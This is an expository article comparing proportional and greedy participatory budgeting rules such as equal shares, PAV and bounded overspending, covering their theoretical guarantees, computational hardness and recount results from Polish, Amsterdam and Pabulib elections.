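Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) gives a committee 1 point for each voter's first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picks the committee with the most points. A sequential version fills one seat at a time. The 2-geometric rule works like PAV, but each further approved member counts half as much as the one before. Phragmén's sequential rule pays all voters virtual money at a steady rate and elects a candidate as soon as the candidate's supporters can afford the seat.

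The table gives the guarantees for 100 seats. A range means that the exact guarantee lies somewhere between the two figures.

| Rule | Fraction of the highest total | Fraction of the most voters anyone could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1 | 0.01 |
| PAV | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sequential PAV | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.50 |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 2-geometric rule | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
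| Monroe's rule | 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Sequential Chamberlin–Courant | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.01 | 1 |

The greedy rule's 0.01 comes from an electorate of 100 groups that are equal in size except that one has an extra member. If each group has its own 100 candidates, the slightly larger group wins every seat. More surprisingly, Monroe's rule has as low a guarantee for the total as Chamberlin–Courant, even though it divides voters evenly among the members, which sounds proportional.

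Proportionality also limits representation, because large groups can claim several seats that could otherwise go to voters with none. Lackner and Skowron prove that no proportional rule can guarantee much more than three quarters of the best possible representation. Brill and Peters show that equal shares reaches three quarters if the leftover seats go to the candidates who represent the most voters still without a representative.

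If equal shares fills a fraction x of the seats, it represents at least a fraction x of the voters, since no voter can pay for more than an equal part of the committee. The remaining seats are enough to reach at least a fraction 1 − x of the others whom the best committee would represent. The full committee therefore achieves at least x + (1 − x)² of the best possible representation, which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4. This guarantee depends on giving the leftover seats to candidates who represent new voters, whereas filling them by votes protects the total instead. Some committees come close to both limits. With 100 seats, a committee can satisfy EJR+ and still guarantee 0.19 of the highest total and 0.55 of the best representation.

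### Projects with different costs

In November 2025, Baychkov and colleagues extended the guarantee for equal shares to participatory budgeting. Let b be the budget, and let c_min and c_max be the costs of the cheapest and the most expensive project. Equal shares, completed with the greedy rule, always keeps at least this fraction of the highest total:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{c_{\min}}{b}} - \frac{c_{\min} + c_{\max}}{b}$$

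With a budget of $1 million and projects that cost between $10,000 and $30,000, the guarantee is 0.16. If every project cost $10,000, it would be 0.18, the same as for a committee of 100.

The formula is the same for cost satisfaction, count satisfaction and the measures between them, as long as equal shares uses the same measure when it compares projects. For cost satisfaction, Baychkov and colleagues also prove that no rule satisfying EJR up to one project can guarantee noticeably more. They don't prove this for count satisfaction.

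Without limits on project costs, neither measure allows a useful guarantee, but they fail in different cases. For count satisfaction, suppose 1,000 voters approve a project that costs the whole budget, and one other voter approves a project cheap enough to fund from that voter's share alone. Equal shares funds the cheap project, which leaves too little money for the large one, so total satisfaction is 1 instead of 1,000. This is a real failure, similar to what would have happened in Helenka.

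For cost satisfaction, suppose instead that one voter approves a $1 million project that would use up the budget, and 1,000 others approve a project that costs $1. Equal shares funds the $1 project, so total cost satisfaction is $1,000 instead of $1 million. This still seems better than funding the $1 million project, which would satisfy one voter and leave 1,000 with nothing. The low ratio is therefore a better argument against total cost satisfaction than against equal shares.

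Even the greedy rule does badly in both cases if it ranks projects by total satisfaction per dollar. Its general guarantee is 1 − c_max/b, which is 0.97 in the example with costs between $10,000 and $30,000. But this assumes that the city knows how voters' satisfaction depends on cost. Baychkov and colleagues show that if the rule ranks projects by one measure in the family and voters' satisfaction follows another, the guarantee must be multiplied by c_min/c_max, which lowers it to 0.32. In the worst case, a city that misjudges what voters value can lose two thirds of the total satisfaction, even under a rule designed to maximise it.

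### The price for the worst-off voter

Proportionality can also conflict with egalitarian welfare. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2020) studies budgets that a city can split between projects in any proportions. A voter's satisfaction is the fraction of the budget that goes to projects they approve.

Suppose 99 voters approve one project and one voter approves another. Splitting the money equally gives everyone a satisfaction of 0.5, the highest possible minimum. A proportional split gives 99% of the money to the first project and 1% to the second.

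| | Equal split | Proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest satisfaction | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Total satisfaction | 50 | 98.02 |
| Gini coefficient of satisfaction | 0 | 0.01 |
| Gini coefficient of the share | 0.49 | 0 |

The proportional split keeps only 2/n of the highest possible minimum satisfaction with n voters, or 2% with 100 voters. Tang and colleagues prove that this is almost exactly the worst case for each of the five group requirements they study. The mildest requirement is that people with identical ballots get a satisfaction at least equal to their fraction of the electorate. Guaranteeing each individual a satisfaction of 1/n doesn't lower the highest possible minimum, because the split that achieves it already provides that guarantee.

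This is a weak criticism of proportionality, since the equal split lets one voter in a hundred direct half the budget. By the other measures, the proportional split is only slightly worse than the equal split, or even better. Proportionality lowers total welfare when it protects small groups from a bloc, and it lowers egalitarian welfare when it protects a large group from a lone outlier. With whole seats or projects, it may not make the worst-off voter any worse off. In the 100-seat election, the proportional committee raises the minimum from 0 to 1, and no committee could raise it further.

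### Why a worst case is a poor forecast

The figure of 0.19 depends on an unusual electorate, in which ten people agree on 100 candidates and nobody else agrees with anyone. If the other 90 voters instead formed nine blocs of ten, each with its own 100 candidates, every candidate would have ten supporters. Every committee, including the proportional one, would then have the same total welfare of 1,000.

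The ten-voter example shows that a guarantee may be a poor guide to how a rule performs in a particular election. The projects cost between 10 and 60 out of a budget of 100, so the formula for equal shares gives −0.07, which guarantees nothing. But equal shares achieves 460 of a possible 560 in cost satisfaction, or 82%. Large differences in cost are common in real votes. The formula is also negative for a budget of €1 million and projects whose costs differ as much as those of Toulouse's birdhouses and cycling project.

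Baychkov and colleagues ran no tests on real ballots. They say their guarantees are unlikely to represent real elections, and they cite other researchers' experiments in which proportional rules did much better. Lackner and Skowron tested voting rules on 500 random elections and 243 built from real rankings. They kept only elections with a clear conflict, in which the committee with the highest total reached at most 90% of the best representation and the committee with the best representation at most 90% of the highest total. PAV, its sequential version and Phragmén's rule still did very well on the total and well on representation.

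Guarantees are more useful for comparing rules, and in those tests the rules ranked in roughly the order that the proofs suggest. Guarantees also give a city something it can act on, because it can set minimum and maximum prices for projects even though it can't control how people vote.

### How hard each measure is to optimise

Calculating any of the three measures for a given result is easy. Finding the result with the best score is harder, and how much harder depends on the measure.

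Total welfare is the easiest measure to maximise. For committees, electing the candidates with the most votes maximises it exactly. When projects differ in cost, this is the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. No known method solves every such problem quickly, but the greedy rule always comes within one project of the best total.

Maximising the minimum is NP-hard, even for committees, because the minimum can be above 0 only if some committee represents every voter, and deciding whether such a committee exists is already NP-hard. A fast method that always reached even 1% of the best minimum would find such a committee whenever one exists, so there is no such method if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured. The number of voters represented is easier to approximate. Adding the candidate who represents the most new voters at each step always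 reaches at least 63% of the best possible number, and Brill and Peters note that no fast method can guarantee more, under the same assumption.

*Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting* proves that even checking whether a given result has the lowest possible Gini coefficient is co-NP-complete. Presenting a result with a lower coefficient shows that it doesn't, but there is no known quick way to confirm that no such result exists. The problem is this hard for cost satisfaction, relative satisfaction and the share, even with two voters and a single round of voting.

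Deciding whether perfect equality of satisfaction is possible can be hard even with two voters, because it can require an exact match between two sums. Suppose one voter approves projects that cost 3, 5 and 8, and the other approves projects that cost 4, 7 and 12. Funding the first voter's 3 and 8 and the second voter's 4 and 7 gives each of them 11, so the Gini coefficient is 0. With long lists of large, irregular costs, finding such a match can take an impractical amount of time. If the costs are small whole numbers, the problem is no longer hard for two voters, but it remains hard for many.

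Proportionality is easy to achieve alone but harder to combine with Pareto optimality. A committee is Pareto-optimal if no other committee is better for one voter and at least as good for all the rest. Equal shares runs quickly and satisfies EJR, but it sometimes picks a committee that isn't Pareto-optimal. PAV always picks a committee that meets both conditions, but computing its result is NP-hard. According to *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Schünke, 2026), it is an open problem whether a fast method can always find a Pareto-optimal committee that satisfies even the one-seat version of EJR. The paper gives a fast method for elections with a simple structure, such as those in which the voters can stand in a line so that each candidate's supporters are next to each other.

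### Equal treatment over several years

If one vote can't treat two groups equally, later votes might make up for it. *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting* examines whether a city can equalise the groups' average welfare, added up over the years.

Exact equality is too strict a requirement. Suppose there are two voters and the city can afford one project a year. In the first year the voters want different projects, and in every later year they want the same one. Whoever loses the first vote stays one project behind forever. But the gap matters less over time, because after 50 years one voter has received 50 projects they wanted and the other 49. The paper therefore studies whether the ratio of the two totals approaches 1.

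For relative satisfaction and two groups of any size, it always can, provided that each voter's ballot fits within the budget and the yearly budget has a ceiling. Under these conditions, a voter's relative satisfaction is the fraction of their ballot, by cost, that the city funds. If the city could fund every project on the list, both groups would average 1. Each project contributes part of that 1 to each group. Since both groups' contributions add up to the same total, neither group can gain more than the other from every project. So there is always a project that helps the group that is behind at least as much as it helps the other group.

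The city can fund such a project every year. Both totals keep growing, but the gap never exceeds 1 because no group can gain more than 1 in a year. Funding only one project a year would waste money, but the paper shows that the city can fund at least one voter's whole ballot each year and still reach the same result.

Cost satisfaction and the share don't have this property. The paper's counterexample has a budget of 10, three voters in the first group and five in the second. Three large projects cost 5 each and three small ones cost 3 each. Each member of the first group approves one large and one small project, and no two of them approve the same project. In the second group, three members each approve a different pair of large projects, and two approve all three small ones. The table shows how much one project adds to each group's average.

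| Measure | Large project, first group | Large project, second group | Small project, first group | Small project, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost satisfaction | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Share | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Relative satisfaction | 0.208 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.133 |

Every project has one supporter among the three members of the first group (33%) and two among the five members of the second (40%). Cost satisfaction and the share give all supporters of a project the same amount, so the second group gains more from every project. If the ballots stay the same each year, the first group never catches up. Relative satisfaction gives more weight to a project on a cheaper ballot, which is just enough to make the large projects favour the first group.

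Requiring ballots to fit within the budget is a serious restriction, because ordinary approval ballots can exceed it. Suppose the city can afford one of two projects each year. The first group has one voter, who approves both projects, and the second has two voters, who each approve a different one. Whichever project is funded, the first group scores 1 every year and the second scores 0.5, by both relative satisfaction and cost satisfaction. The paper also leaves open whether the result extends to three or more groups, and most cities have more than two districts.

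### Proportionality that welfare numbers can't capture

Peters and Skowron argue that some kinds of proportionality depend on more than the voters' welfare numbers, but all the comparisons above rely on those numbers alone. Their first example has six voters and 12 seats. Voters 1 to 3 all approve the same three candidates, and each also approves one candidate that nobody else does. Voters 4 to 6 approve three candidates each, with no overlap.

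Equal shares elects all six candidates whom voters 1 to 3 approve and two candidates for each of the other three voters. The voters' count satisfaction is 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2. PAV elects the three shared candidates and all nine candidates whom voters 4 to 6 approve, which gives every voter 3. Both committees satisfy EJR and give a total satisfaction of 18. PAV's committee has a higher minimum (3 instead of 2) and a lower Gini coefficient (0 instead of 0.17). But voters 1 to 3 are half the electorate, and under PAV they decide only three of the 12 seats. Peters and Skowron describe this as a choice between a fair distribution of welfare and a fair distribution of power.

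This election also shows that equality can conflict with stability. Voters 1 to 3 could object that with half the seats they could elect their own six candidates and have four approved members each. A committee is in the core if no group can make such an objection. In this election, every committee in the core leaves an inequality that a transfer from a better-off voter to a worse-off one would reduce. So anyone who always follows the principle of transfers, as the Gini coefficient does, must sometimes reject every committee in the core. PAV follows the principle and guarantees that no group can use its share of the seats to more than double every member's satisfaction. No other rule that follows the principle can guarantee a factor below two.

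Peters and Skowron then prove a more general result about welfarist rules, which choose a committee using only the voters' satisfaction numbers. The proof compares two elections, each with eight voters and 20 seats. In both, voters 1 to 4 support none of the candidates that voters 5 to 8 support, so each half can claim ten seats.

- In the first election, voters 1 to 4 share two candidates, and voters 5 to 8 share two others. Voters 1 and 2 share five more, as do voters 3 and 4. Voters 5 and 6 share four more, as do voters 7 and 8. Ten seats for each half, with the widely shared candidates elected first, give every voter 6.
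- In the second election, voters 1 to 4 share six candidates, and each approves one more alone. Voters 5 and 6 share five candidates, as do voters 7 and 8, and each of these four also approves one more alone. Ten seats for each half give voters 1 to 4 a satisfaction of 7 and voters 5 to 8 a satisfaction of 5.

Both lists of numbers are possible in both elections. For example, everyone would get 6 in the second election if it elected only the six shared candidates for voters 1 to 4 and all 14 for voters 5 to 8. A welfarist rule would have to prefer the sixes in one election and the sevens and fives in the other, which it cannot do because it uses only the lists. Peters and Skowron prove a similar result for the core. They prove another, among Pareto-optimal rules, for the requirement that equal budgets of virtual money could have produced the committee.

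Utilitarian welfare, egalitarian welfare and the Gini coefficient all use only such a list when they measure satisfaction. The total is 48 for both lists, so utilitarian welfare ranks them equally. Egalitarian welfare and the Gini coefficient rank the list of sixes as better in both elections, even though the committee that produces it in the second election isn't proportional. A lower Gini coefficient of satisfaction can therefore be a sign that a rule has departed from this kind of proportionality. Welfarist rules can still satisfy other kinds, since PAV is welfarist and satisfies EJR.

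The share avoids this problem because it depends on how many other people approved each project. If each seat costs 1, the proportional committee gives all eight voters a share of 2.5 in both elections, and the alternatives give unequal shares. But the share can be the same for committees that give voters very different numbers of approved members. Peters and Skowron describe elections in which all voters approve the same k candidates and each also approves one candidate whom no one else approves. With 100 voters, 100 seats and k = 100, electing the shared candidates gives everyone 100 approved members, and electing the individual ones gives everyone one. Every voter's share is 1 under both committees, so the average, minimum and Gini coefficient of the share are also the same. The committee of individual candidates fails EJR, because the voters together can claim all 100 seats.

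## Recounts of real ballots under rival rules

A recount estimates what a city would gain or lose by changing its voting rule. A researcher applies a different rule to the ballots, project costs and budget of a past election, then compares the two results on the measures of welfare and inequality. Because only the rule changes, any difference between the results comes from it.

Most of the ballots come from the Pabulib archive. Faliszewski and colleagues released it with data from over 650 elections, most of them Polish, and it has since grown to more than 1,300. Each file lists the budget, every ballot and the cost of every project. Ballot formats differ by city; for example, voters in Kraków give 3, 2 and 1 points to three projects, and voters in Częstochowa distribute 10 points as they like. Pabulib also has an online tool that runs several rules on these ballots, with one rule chosen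 by the user as the baseline for the others. All the cities in the tool use the greedy rule in separate district votes.

Because researchers share one archive, their studies overlap. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

A recount also makes the doubtful assumption that people would have cast the same ballots and proposed the same projects under the other rule. Under equal shares, a voter who leaves a sure winner off the ballot keeps virtual money for other projects, so some people would have a reason to vote differently. Proposers also seem to respond to the rules. Faliszewski and colleagues compared project costs in different cities and concluded that letting voters choose only one project discourages small, cheap proposals. A recount therefore tests equal shares on a list of projects that the greedy rule may have influenced.

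Two studies suggest that changing the ballots affects results less under equal shares than under the greedy rule. In four Polish cities where voters give points, Faliszewski and colleagues replaced each ballot with a plain list of the projects that had received any. Under equal shares, 78 to 87% of the money originally spent went to projects that won again. Under the greedy rule, the figure was 26 to 56% in district votes and about 40% in citywide ones. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, had 1,800 people vote in four controlled elections. The greedy results depended heavily on the type of ballot and on how many people took part, while the equal-shares results stayed much the same even when most people didn't vote. So a recount under equal shares probably still holds if people vote somewhat differently. Neither study tested strategic voting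 or a different list of projects.

### Seven Polish cities

Faliszewski and colleagues recounted votes from Warsaw, Kraków, Wrocław, Gdańsk, Katowice, Częstochowa and Zabrze. They ran each rule once with separate district votes, as the cities do, and once with all projects competing in a single citywide vote. For equal shares, they used the completion method that raises every voter's starting sum and then adds a greedy top-up. For both rules, they set a voter's satisfaction with a project equal to its cost.

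The differences were large in citywide votes in Warsaw:

| Measure | Equal shares compared with the greedy rule |
|---|---|
| Average cost satisfaction | 13% lower |
| Average count satisfaction | 43% higher |
| Exclusion ratio | 6% instead of 16% |
| Improvement margin, count satisfaction | 59% |
| Improvement margin, cost satisfaction | 17% |

The 13% loss was the largest in any of the cities. More surprisingly, the last row shows that more voters gained than lost from equal shares even by cost satisfaction, although the average fell. The voters who lost must therefore have lost more per person than the others gained.

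Power inequality, the average distance of voters' shares from an equal part of the budget, was also much lower under equal shares. The Gini coefficient can't be lower than the exclusion ratio, so it averaged at least 0.16 under the greedy rule in these votes. Under equal shares that lower bound was 0.06, though a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller coefficient.

Faliszewski and colleagues also applied the idea behind power inequality to districts. They added up the shares of each district's voters, compared the sum with a part of the budget proportional to the district's number of voters, and averaged the relative differences. A score of 0 means every district got exactly its proportional part.

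| City | Equal shares, citywide | Greedy, by district | Greedy, citywide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Częstochowa | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Gdańsk | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Katowice | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Kraków | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Warsaw | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Wrocław | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Zabrze | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.41 |

Cities hold separate district votes largely to make sure that every district gets its share of the budget. By this measure, a single citywide vote under equal shares would do that better in all seven cities. However, the measure isn't neutral, because it divides the money by the number of voters rather than residents. A city that funds a district according to its population scores badly if few of the residents vote.

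A citywide vote can also avoid some odd results. In 2021, Warsaw residents voted on two improvements to Modlińska Street. New plants, a citywide project, cost 435,000 złoty and received 12,463 votes. A new pavement, a Białołęka district project, cost 630,000 złoty and received 1,932 votes. Even within Białołęka, the plants received more than twice as many votes as the pavement. But the pavement won and the plants lost, because the two projects were competing in different votes.

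Equal shares changes the results less when the districts stay separate, but in the same direction. *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction*, a page on the website about equal shares, recounts Warsaw's district votes from 2020 to 2022. The average voter had approved 4.5 of the winning projects in the actual results and 6 under equal shares, and the average did not fall in any district. The fraction of voters with at least one winning project rose from about 87% to 93%. In Bielany in 2022, it rose from 80% to 94%. In the few cases where the fraction fell, it fell by at most one percentage point. Under equal shares, the average voter's approved projects received 24% of the budget instead of 27%.

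The recounts also show which kinds of projects had been losing out. Warsaw labels its projects by topic, so Faliszewski and colleagues could compare each topic's share of the votes with its share of the spending. In Bielany in 2020, education projects received 33% of the votes. The greedy rule spent 5% of the money on them, and equal shares would have spent 26%. Spending under equal shares would have been closer to the votes than spending under the greedy rule in 93% of the district elections from 2020 to 2023.

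### The effect of the completion

Without a completion, equal shares spent only a third to a half of the money in these cities, so much of the result depends on the completion. Faliszewski and colleagues compared three completions. Topping up with the greedy rule alone gave slightly higher average satisfaction than raising the starting sum first, but it left more voters with nothing and made the shares less equal, as one would expect when the greedy rule spends much of the budget.

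The third completion treats every voter as if they got a tiny amount of satisfaction from every project, including those they did not approve. When a project's supporters run out of money, they can then use the money of voters who did not approve it. This completion had the worst average satisfaction, power inequality and exclusion ratio of the three.

When satisfaction equals cost, raising the starting sum also clearly beat the other completions in head-to-head comparisons. The choice of completion mattered much less for the version of equal shares that counts projects.

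### Thirty-five votes in Amsterdam

*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* tests both rules on neighbourhood votes from 2019 to 2022. The median vote had 3,218 voters, 34 projects and a budget of €250,000, and the projects together typically cost about three and a half times the budget.

Equal shares moved 17% of the budget to different projects when the greedy rule was used to spend the leftover money, and 21% when the starting sum was increased first. In both cases it funded more projects, with a lower median cost. These differences were statistically significant in paired t-tests, which compare the two rules election by election to check whether chance could easily explain a consistent difference.

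Average cost satisfaction fell slightly under equal shares. The Gini coefficients of cost satisfaction and of the share also fell, so both were distributed more equally. The fraction of voters with at least one funded project rose from 94% to 96 or 97%, which roughly halves the number without one. In a vote with 3,000 participants, about 70 more people would have had a project funded.

The lower exclusion ratio can explain only a little of the change in the Gini coefficients. If inequality among the voters who got something had stayed the same, a three-percentage-point drop in exclusion would have lowered a coefficient by at most 0.03. Any further fall must come from smaller gaps between those voters.

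Three cases illustrate the averages at the neighbourhood level. The study ranked the 15 votes with labelled topics by how much equal shares improved equality and brought spending by topic closer to the ballots.

| Neighbourhood | Place in the ranking | Funded only by the greedy rule | Funded only by equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamantbuurt, 2021 | Lowest | 1 project, €29,000 | 2 projects, €28,250 |
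| Noord Oost, 2022 | Median | 1 project, €59,000 | 11 projects, €57,781 |
| Geuzenveld Slotermeer, 2022 | Highest | 2 projects, €147,000 | 14 projects, €147,260 |

In Diamantbuurt, equal shares replaced container gardens with new playground equipment and a music project, and its spending by topic matched the ballots slightly less well. Even there, the least satisfied voters did better under equal shares. In Geuzenveld Slotermeer, equal shares replaced a set of fountains and a playground makeover with smaller projects, including help for pupils who had fallen behind during the pandemic.

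Across the 15 votes, equal shares did not significantly improve the match by topic, unlike in Warsaw, but 15 elections may be too few to detect a modest effect. The two studies also measure voters' preferences differently. In Warsaw, each approved project on a ballot counts equally, whereas in Amsterdam an expensive project counts for more, which favors a rule that funds expensive projects.

### How close voters can get to a fair share

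Both studies compare one rule with another. Maly and colleagues instead compared rules with the best possible result. They took 353 elections with up to 65 projects from Pabulib and searched for the outcome that brought voters closest to their fair share, which is an equal part of the budget or less if a voter approved too little to reach it. One of their scores is the capped ratio:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left(\frac{\text{share}_i}{\text{fair share}_i},\ 1\right)$$

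A voter with at least their fair share counts as 1, and a voter with nothing counts as 0. In the ten-voter example, the greedy result scores 0.6 and the equal-shares result scores 1.

Even the best possible outcomes gave voters on average only 45% of their fair share in small elections and 75% in larger ones. Only one of the 353 elections, with three projects and 198 voters, had a possible outcome that gave every voter their fair share. Removing projects that cost more than their supporters' combined portion of the budget helped, but would have meant dropping between 30% and 70% of the projects. Removing unpopular projects did not help.

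Maly and colleagues also tried lowering the target to a fifth of the fair share. The best possible score rose by only about 10%. It would have risen much more if many voters had been getting half or a third of their fair share, so most of the shortfall seems to come from voters who get almost nothing. This supports using the exclusion ratio as a rough guide to fairness in real elections, even though it doesn't count anything beyond a voter's first project.

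The greedy rule came surprisingly close to the best possible capped ratio. Maly and colleagues think this is likely because it spent about 90% of the budget, while equal shares, which they ran without a completion, spent about 40%. Funding one more project can raise the capped ratio but never lower it, so the comparison favours rules that spend more.

The study's other score is the average distance between a voter's share and their fair share, so a rule also scores worse when voters get too much. On this score, equal shares did better than Phragmén's sequential rule, which spent about as much as the greedy rule. But this score has the opposite bias. Like power inequality, it can improve when a rule leaves money unspent. A fair test would need a completed version of equal shares, so the study is better evidence about how much fairness is possible than about which rule provides it.

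### Small elections and bounded overspending

*Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* compares these rules on all 1,274 elections then in Pabulib. Many are small, and equal shares does worse on those.

The vote in Helenka, a district of Zabrze, is the clearest example. Of the 414 voters, 403 wanted to modernise the sports facilities, which cost the whole budget of 310,000, and 11 wanted a plant sculpture for 6,000. Each voter starts with about 749, so the 403 supporters together have about 301,800, roughly 8,200 too little. The other 11 have about 8,200 and can buy their sculpture, after which the sports facilities no longer fit the budget.

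The usual completion does not solve the problem. Once the starting sum reaches about 769, the 403 voters can afford the sports facilities, but the 11 can still afford the sculpture. Funding both would exceed the budget, so the procedure returns to the previous result, in which only the sculpture wins.

Bounded overspending relaxes the limit on what supporters can pay. For each project, the rule calculates the payment per unit of satisfaction, ρ, at which supporters could cover a fraction α of the project. It then funds in full the project with the lowest ρ/α. Dividing by α penalizes projects that their supporters can't fully afford. Supporters pay what they can, and the budget covers the rest.

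In Helenka, the sports facilities easily beat the sculpture. Their supporters can pay 97% of the cost, with ρ equal to 1/403, and dividing ρ by 0.97 gives about 0.0025. The sculpture's supporters can pay in full, but its ρ is 1/11, or about 0.09.

A simple calculation shows how large a majority has to be to win in this way. Suppose a fraction s of the n voters want a project that costs the whole budget, and all the others want a cheap one that they can afford. The value of ρ/α is 1/(s²n) for the large project and 1/((1 − s)n) for the cheap one, so the large project wins if

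$$s^2 > 1 - s$$

This holds when s is above about 0.618. The rule in effect requires a supermajority of 62% before one group can take everything.

The next table shows averages over the whole archive. Equal shares again uses its usual completion. The last row covers only elections with approval ballots and uses EJR+ up to one project, a strict test of proportionality.

| Measure | Greedy | Equal shares | Bounded overspending |
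|---|---|---|---|
| Cost satisfaction, relative to greedy | 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Count satisfaction, relative to greedy | 1 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Exclusion ratio | 19.9% | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Elections that fail the proportionality test | 26.2% | 0% | 4.6% |

Equal shares reduces exclusion by only about two percentage points here, far less than in Warsaw. The number of projects in each election explains the difference.

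| Number of projects | Exclusion, greedy | Exclusion, equal shares | Exclusion, bounded overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 20.6% | 22.9% | 20.1% |
| 9 to 16 | 20.9% | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| 17 to 28 | 17.8% | 13.4% | 12.6% |
| 29 or more | 19.9% | 13.5% | 12.7% |

In the smallest elections, equal shares leaves more voters with nothing than the greedy rule does, and the difference is statistically significant. The Amsterdam study couldn't have found this, because it left out elections with fewer than ten projects.

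The loss from switching also varies widely between elections, which averages don't show. In at least half of the smallest elections, equal shares loses no cost satisfaction. In the worst tenth, it achieves 26% or less of the greedy rule's cost satisfaction. The researchers saw no clear case like Helenka in elections where every project cost at most 30% of the budget, so a city could avoid most of the danger by capping project costs. In a small district, though, a cap might rule out the one project that most people want.

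The comparison also depends on the type of ballot. In elections where each voter chooses a single project, the exclusion ratio is 41.4% under the greedy rule and 43.4% under equal shares. At most one project that a voter chose can be funded, so average count satisfaction is 1 minus the exclusion ratio, and equal shares does worse on both. With approval ballots, equal shares lowers the exclusion ratio from 13.9% to 11.9% and raises average count satisfaction by 29%.

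These figures also confirm that egalitarian welfare is not very informative about real elections. Under both the greedy rule and equal shares, at least nine in ten elections with nine or more projects left some voter with nothing, which makes egalitarian welfare 0.

Bounded overspending can fund projects with a single supporter while leaving far more popular ones unfunded. Suppose 1,000 voters have a budget of 10, and every project costs 1. Seven hundred voters approve the same ten projects, and each of the other 300 approves one project that nobody else does. The rule funds seven of the shared projects. Their supporters have then run out of money, so the rule spends the remaining 3 on projects with one supporter each. Equal shares with its usual completion would fund all ten shared projects. So would a modified version of bounded overspending, which has almost the same averages on real ballots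 as the original.

*A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* updates the comparison to 2026 with over 1,300 elections. Equal shares achieves 82 to 84% of the greedy rule's cost satisfaction, depending on the size of the election. Bounded overspending achieves 94% in elections with at most ten projects and 87% in larger ones. The paper also introduces a version of bounded overspending that handles further restrictions, such as separate budgets for different types of project. The next table compares this version with the greedy rule. Violations are the average number per election of unfunded projects whose supporters could object under the proportionality test.

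| Number of projects | Exclusion, greedy | Exclusion, new version | Violations, greedy | Violations, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 20.6% | 21% | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| 11 to 30 | 19.1% | 15.2% | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| More than 30 | 19.9% | 13.3% | 2.9 | 0.005 |

The new version leaves far fewer voters with nothing in large elections, but not in small ones, probably because a short list of projects gives any rule few ways to satisfy more people. Most of the elections were also in the earlier test, so this one checks the pattern but does not provide a new sample.

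### Which results follow from the design of the rules

Some of these comparisons had a predictable winner. The greedy rule aims for high total cost satisfaction, so it should have the highest average. *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction* acknowledges this and adds that any other result must therefore do worse on this measure.

That is slightly too strong, because a large project may block better ones. Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six approve a project costing 70, voters 1 to 5 approve a second costing 50, and voters 6 to 10 approve a third costing 50. The greedy rule funds the first project, for a total cost satisfaction of 420, and has too little left for another. Equal shares can't fund the first project, because its six supporters have only 60 between them, so it funds the other two, for a total of 500. Such cases are exceptions, and the greedy rule's lead on average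 cost satisfaction is weak evidence of its merits.

Equal shares also has an advantage on some measures by design. Because it tries to equalise payments, it should do well on power inequality, the Gini coefficient of the share and the division of money between districts. It has been proven always to pass the proportionality test, so counting violations in real elections can only show how often other rules fail.

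The direction of the loss in cost satisfaction was known in advance, but its size was not. The worst-case guarantee is often useless when project costs vary widely, so the measured losses of 13% in Warsaw and 16% across the archive add information. It was also unclear which rule would have the lower exclusion ratio, since neither aims to minimise it, and the small elections show that either rule can have the lower one. The same is true of count satisfaction when both rules equate satisfaction with cost.

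The head-to-head comparison by cost satisfaction may be the most informative, because it uses the greedy rule's own measure and equal shares could easily have lost. In Warsaw, more voters gained than lost under equal shares, but the Amsterdam study describes the change as a gain for a minority at the bottom at the expense of a majority at the top. Its charts rank voters from least to most satisfied, though, so they don't show whether a particular person gained or lost. An improvement margin for the Amsterdam votes would show whether the two cities differ.

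It is also unclear how much of the advantage of equal shares comes from proportionality and how much from its preference for cheaper projects. Faliszewski and colleagues tested another version of the greedy rule, which ranks projects by votes per unit of money. Its average count satisfaction, exclusion ratio and power inequality were all only slightly higher than those of the version of equal shares that counts projects. A city could therefore probably reduce exclusion a good deal just by considering prices when it ranks projects. This would not be guaranteed, though, because a majority with enough cheap projects could still take the whole budget.

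A city could also divide the budget between two rules. Baychkov and colleagues studied mixed rules in which, for example, the greedy rule allocates the first 60% of the money and equal shares allocates the rest, with smaller starting sums for voters who already have funded projects. On real ballots, some of these mixtures balanced total welfare and proportionality well. The split is a political choice, because it depends on how much total satisfaction the city will give up for a more proportional result.

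## Elections and experiments: what people report and judge fair

In recounts, researchers infer voters' satisfaction from their ballots. They have to ask people whether they agree with the figures, so they have surveyed residents of a Swiss city that voted under equal shares and run experiments in which students rate or choose between results.

### Wieliczka, Świecie and later votes

In spring 2023, Wieliczka in Poland became the first town to vote under equal shares, according to AGH University's *How to please voters. The Method of Equal Shares*. Its "Green Million" vote paid for environmental projects. Świecie, another Polish town, used the rule later that year. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares both results with what the greedy rule would have chosen from the same ballots.

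| | Wieliczka | Świecie |
|---|---|---|
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 22 |
| Winners under the greedy rule | 23 | 9 |
| Winners under equal shares | 30 | 17 |
| Representation of voters' preferences, greedy | 61% | 61% |
| Representation of voters' preferences, equal shares | 71% | 80% |

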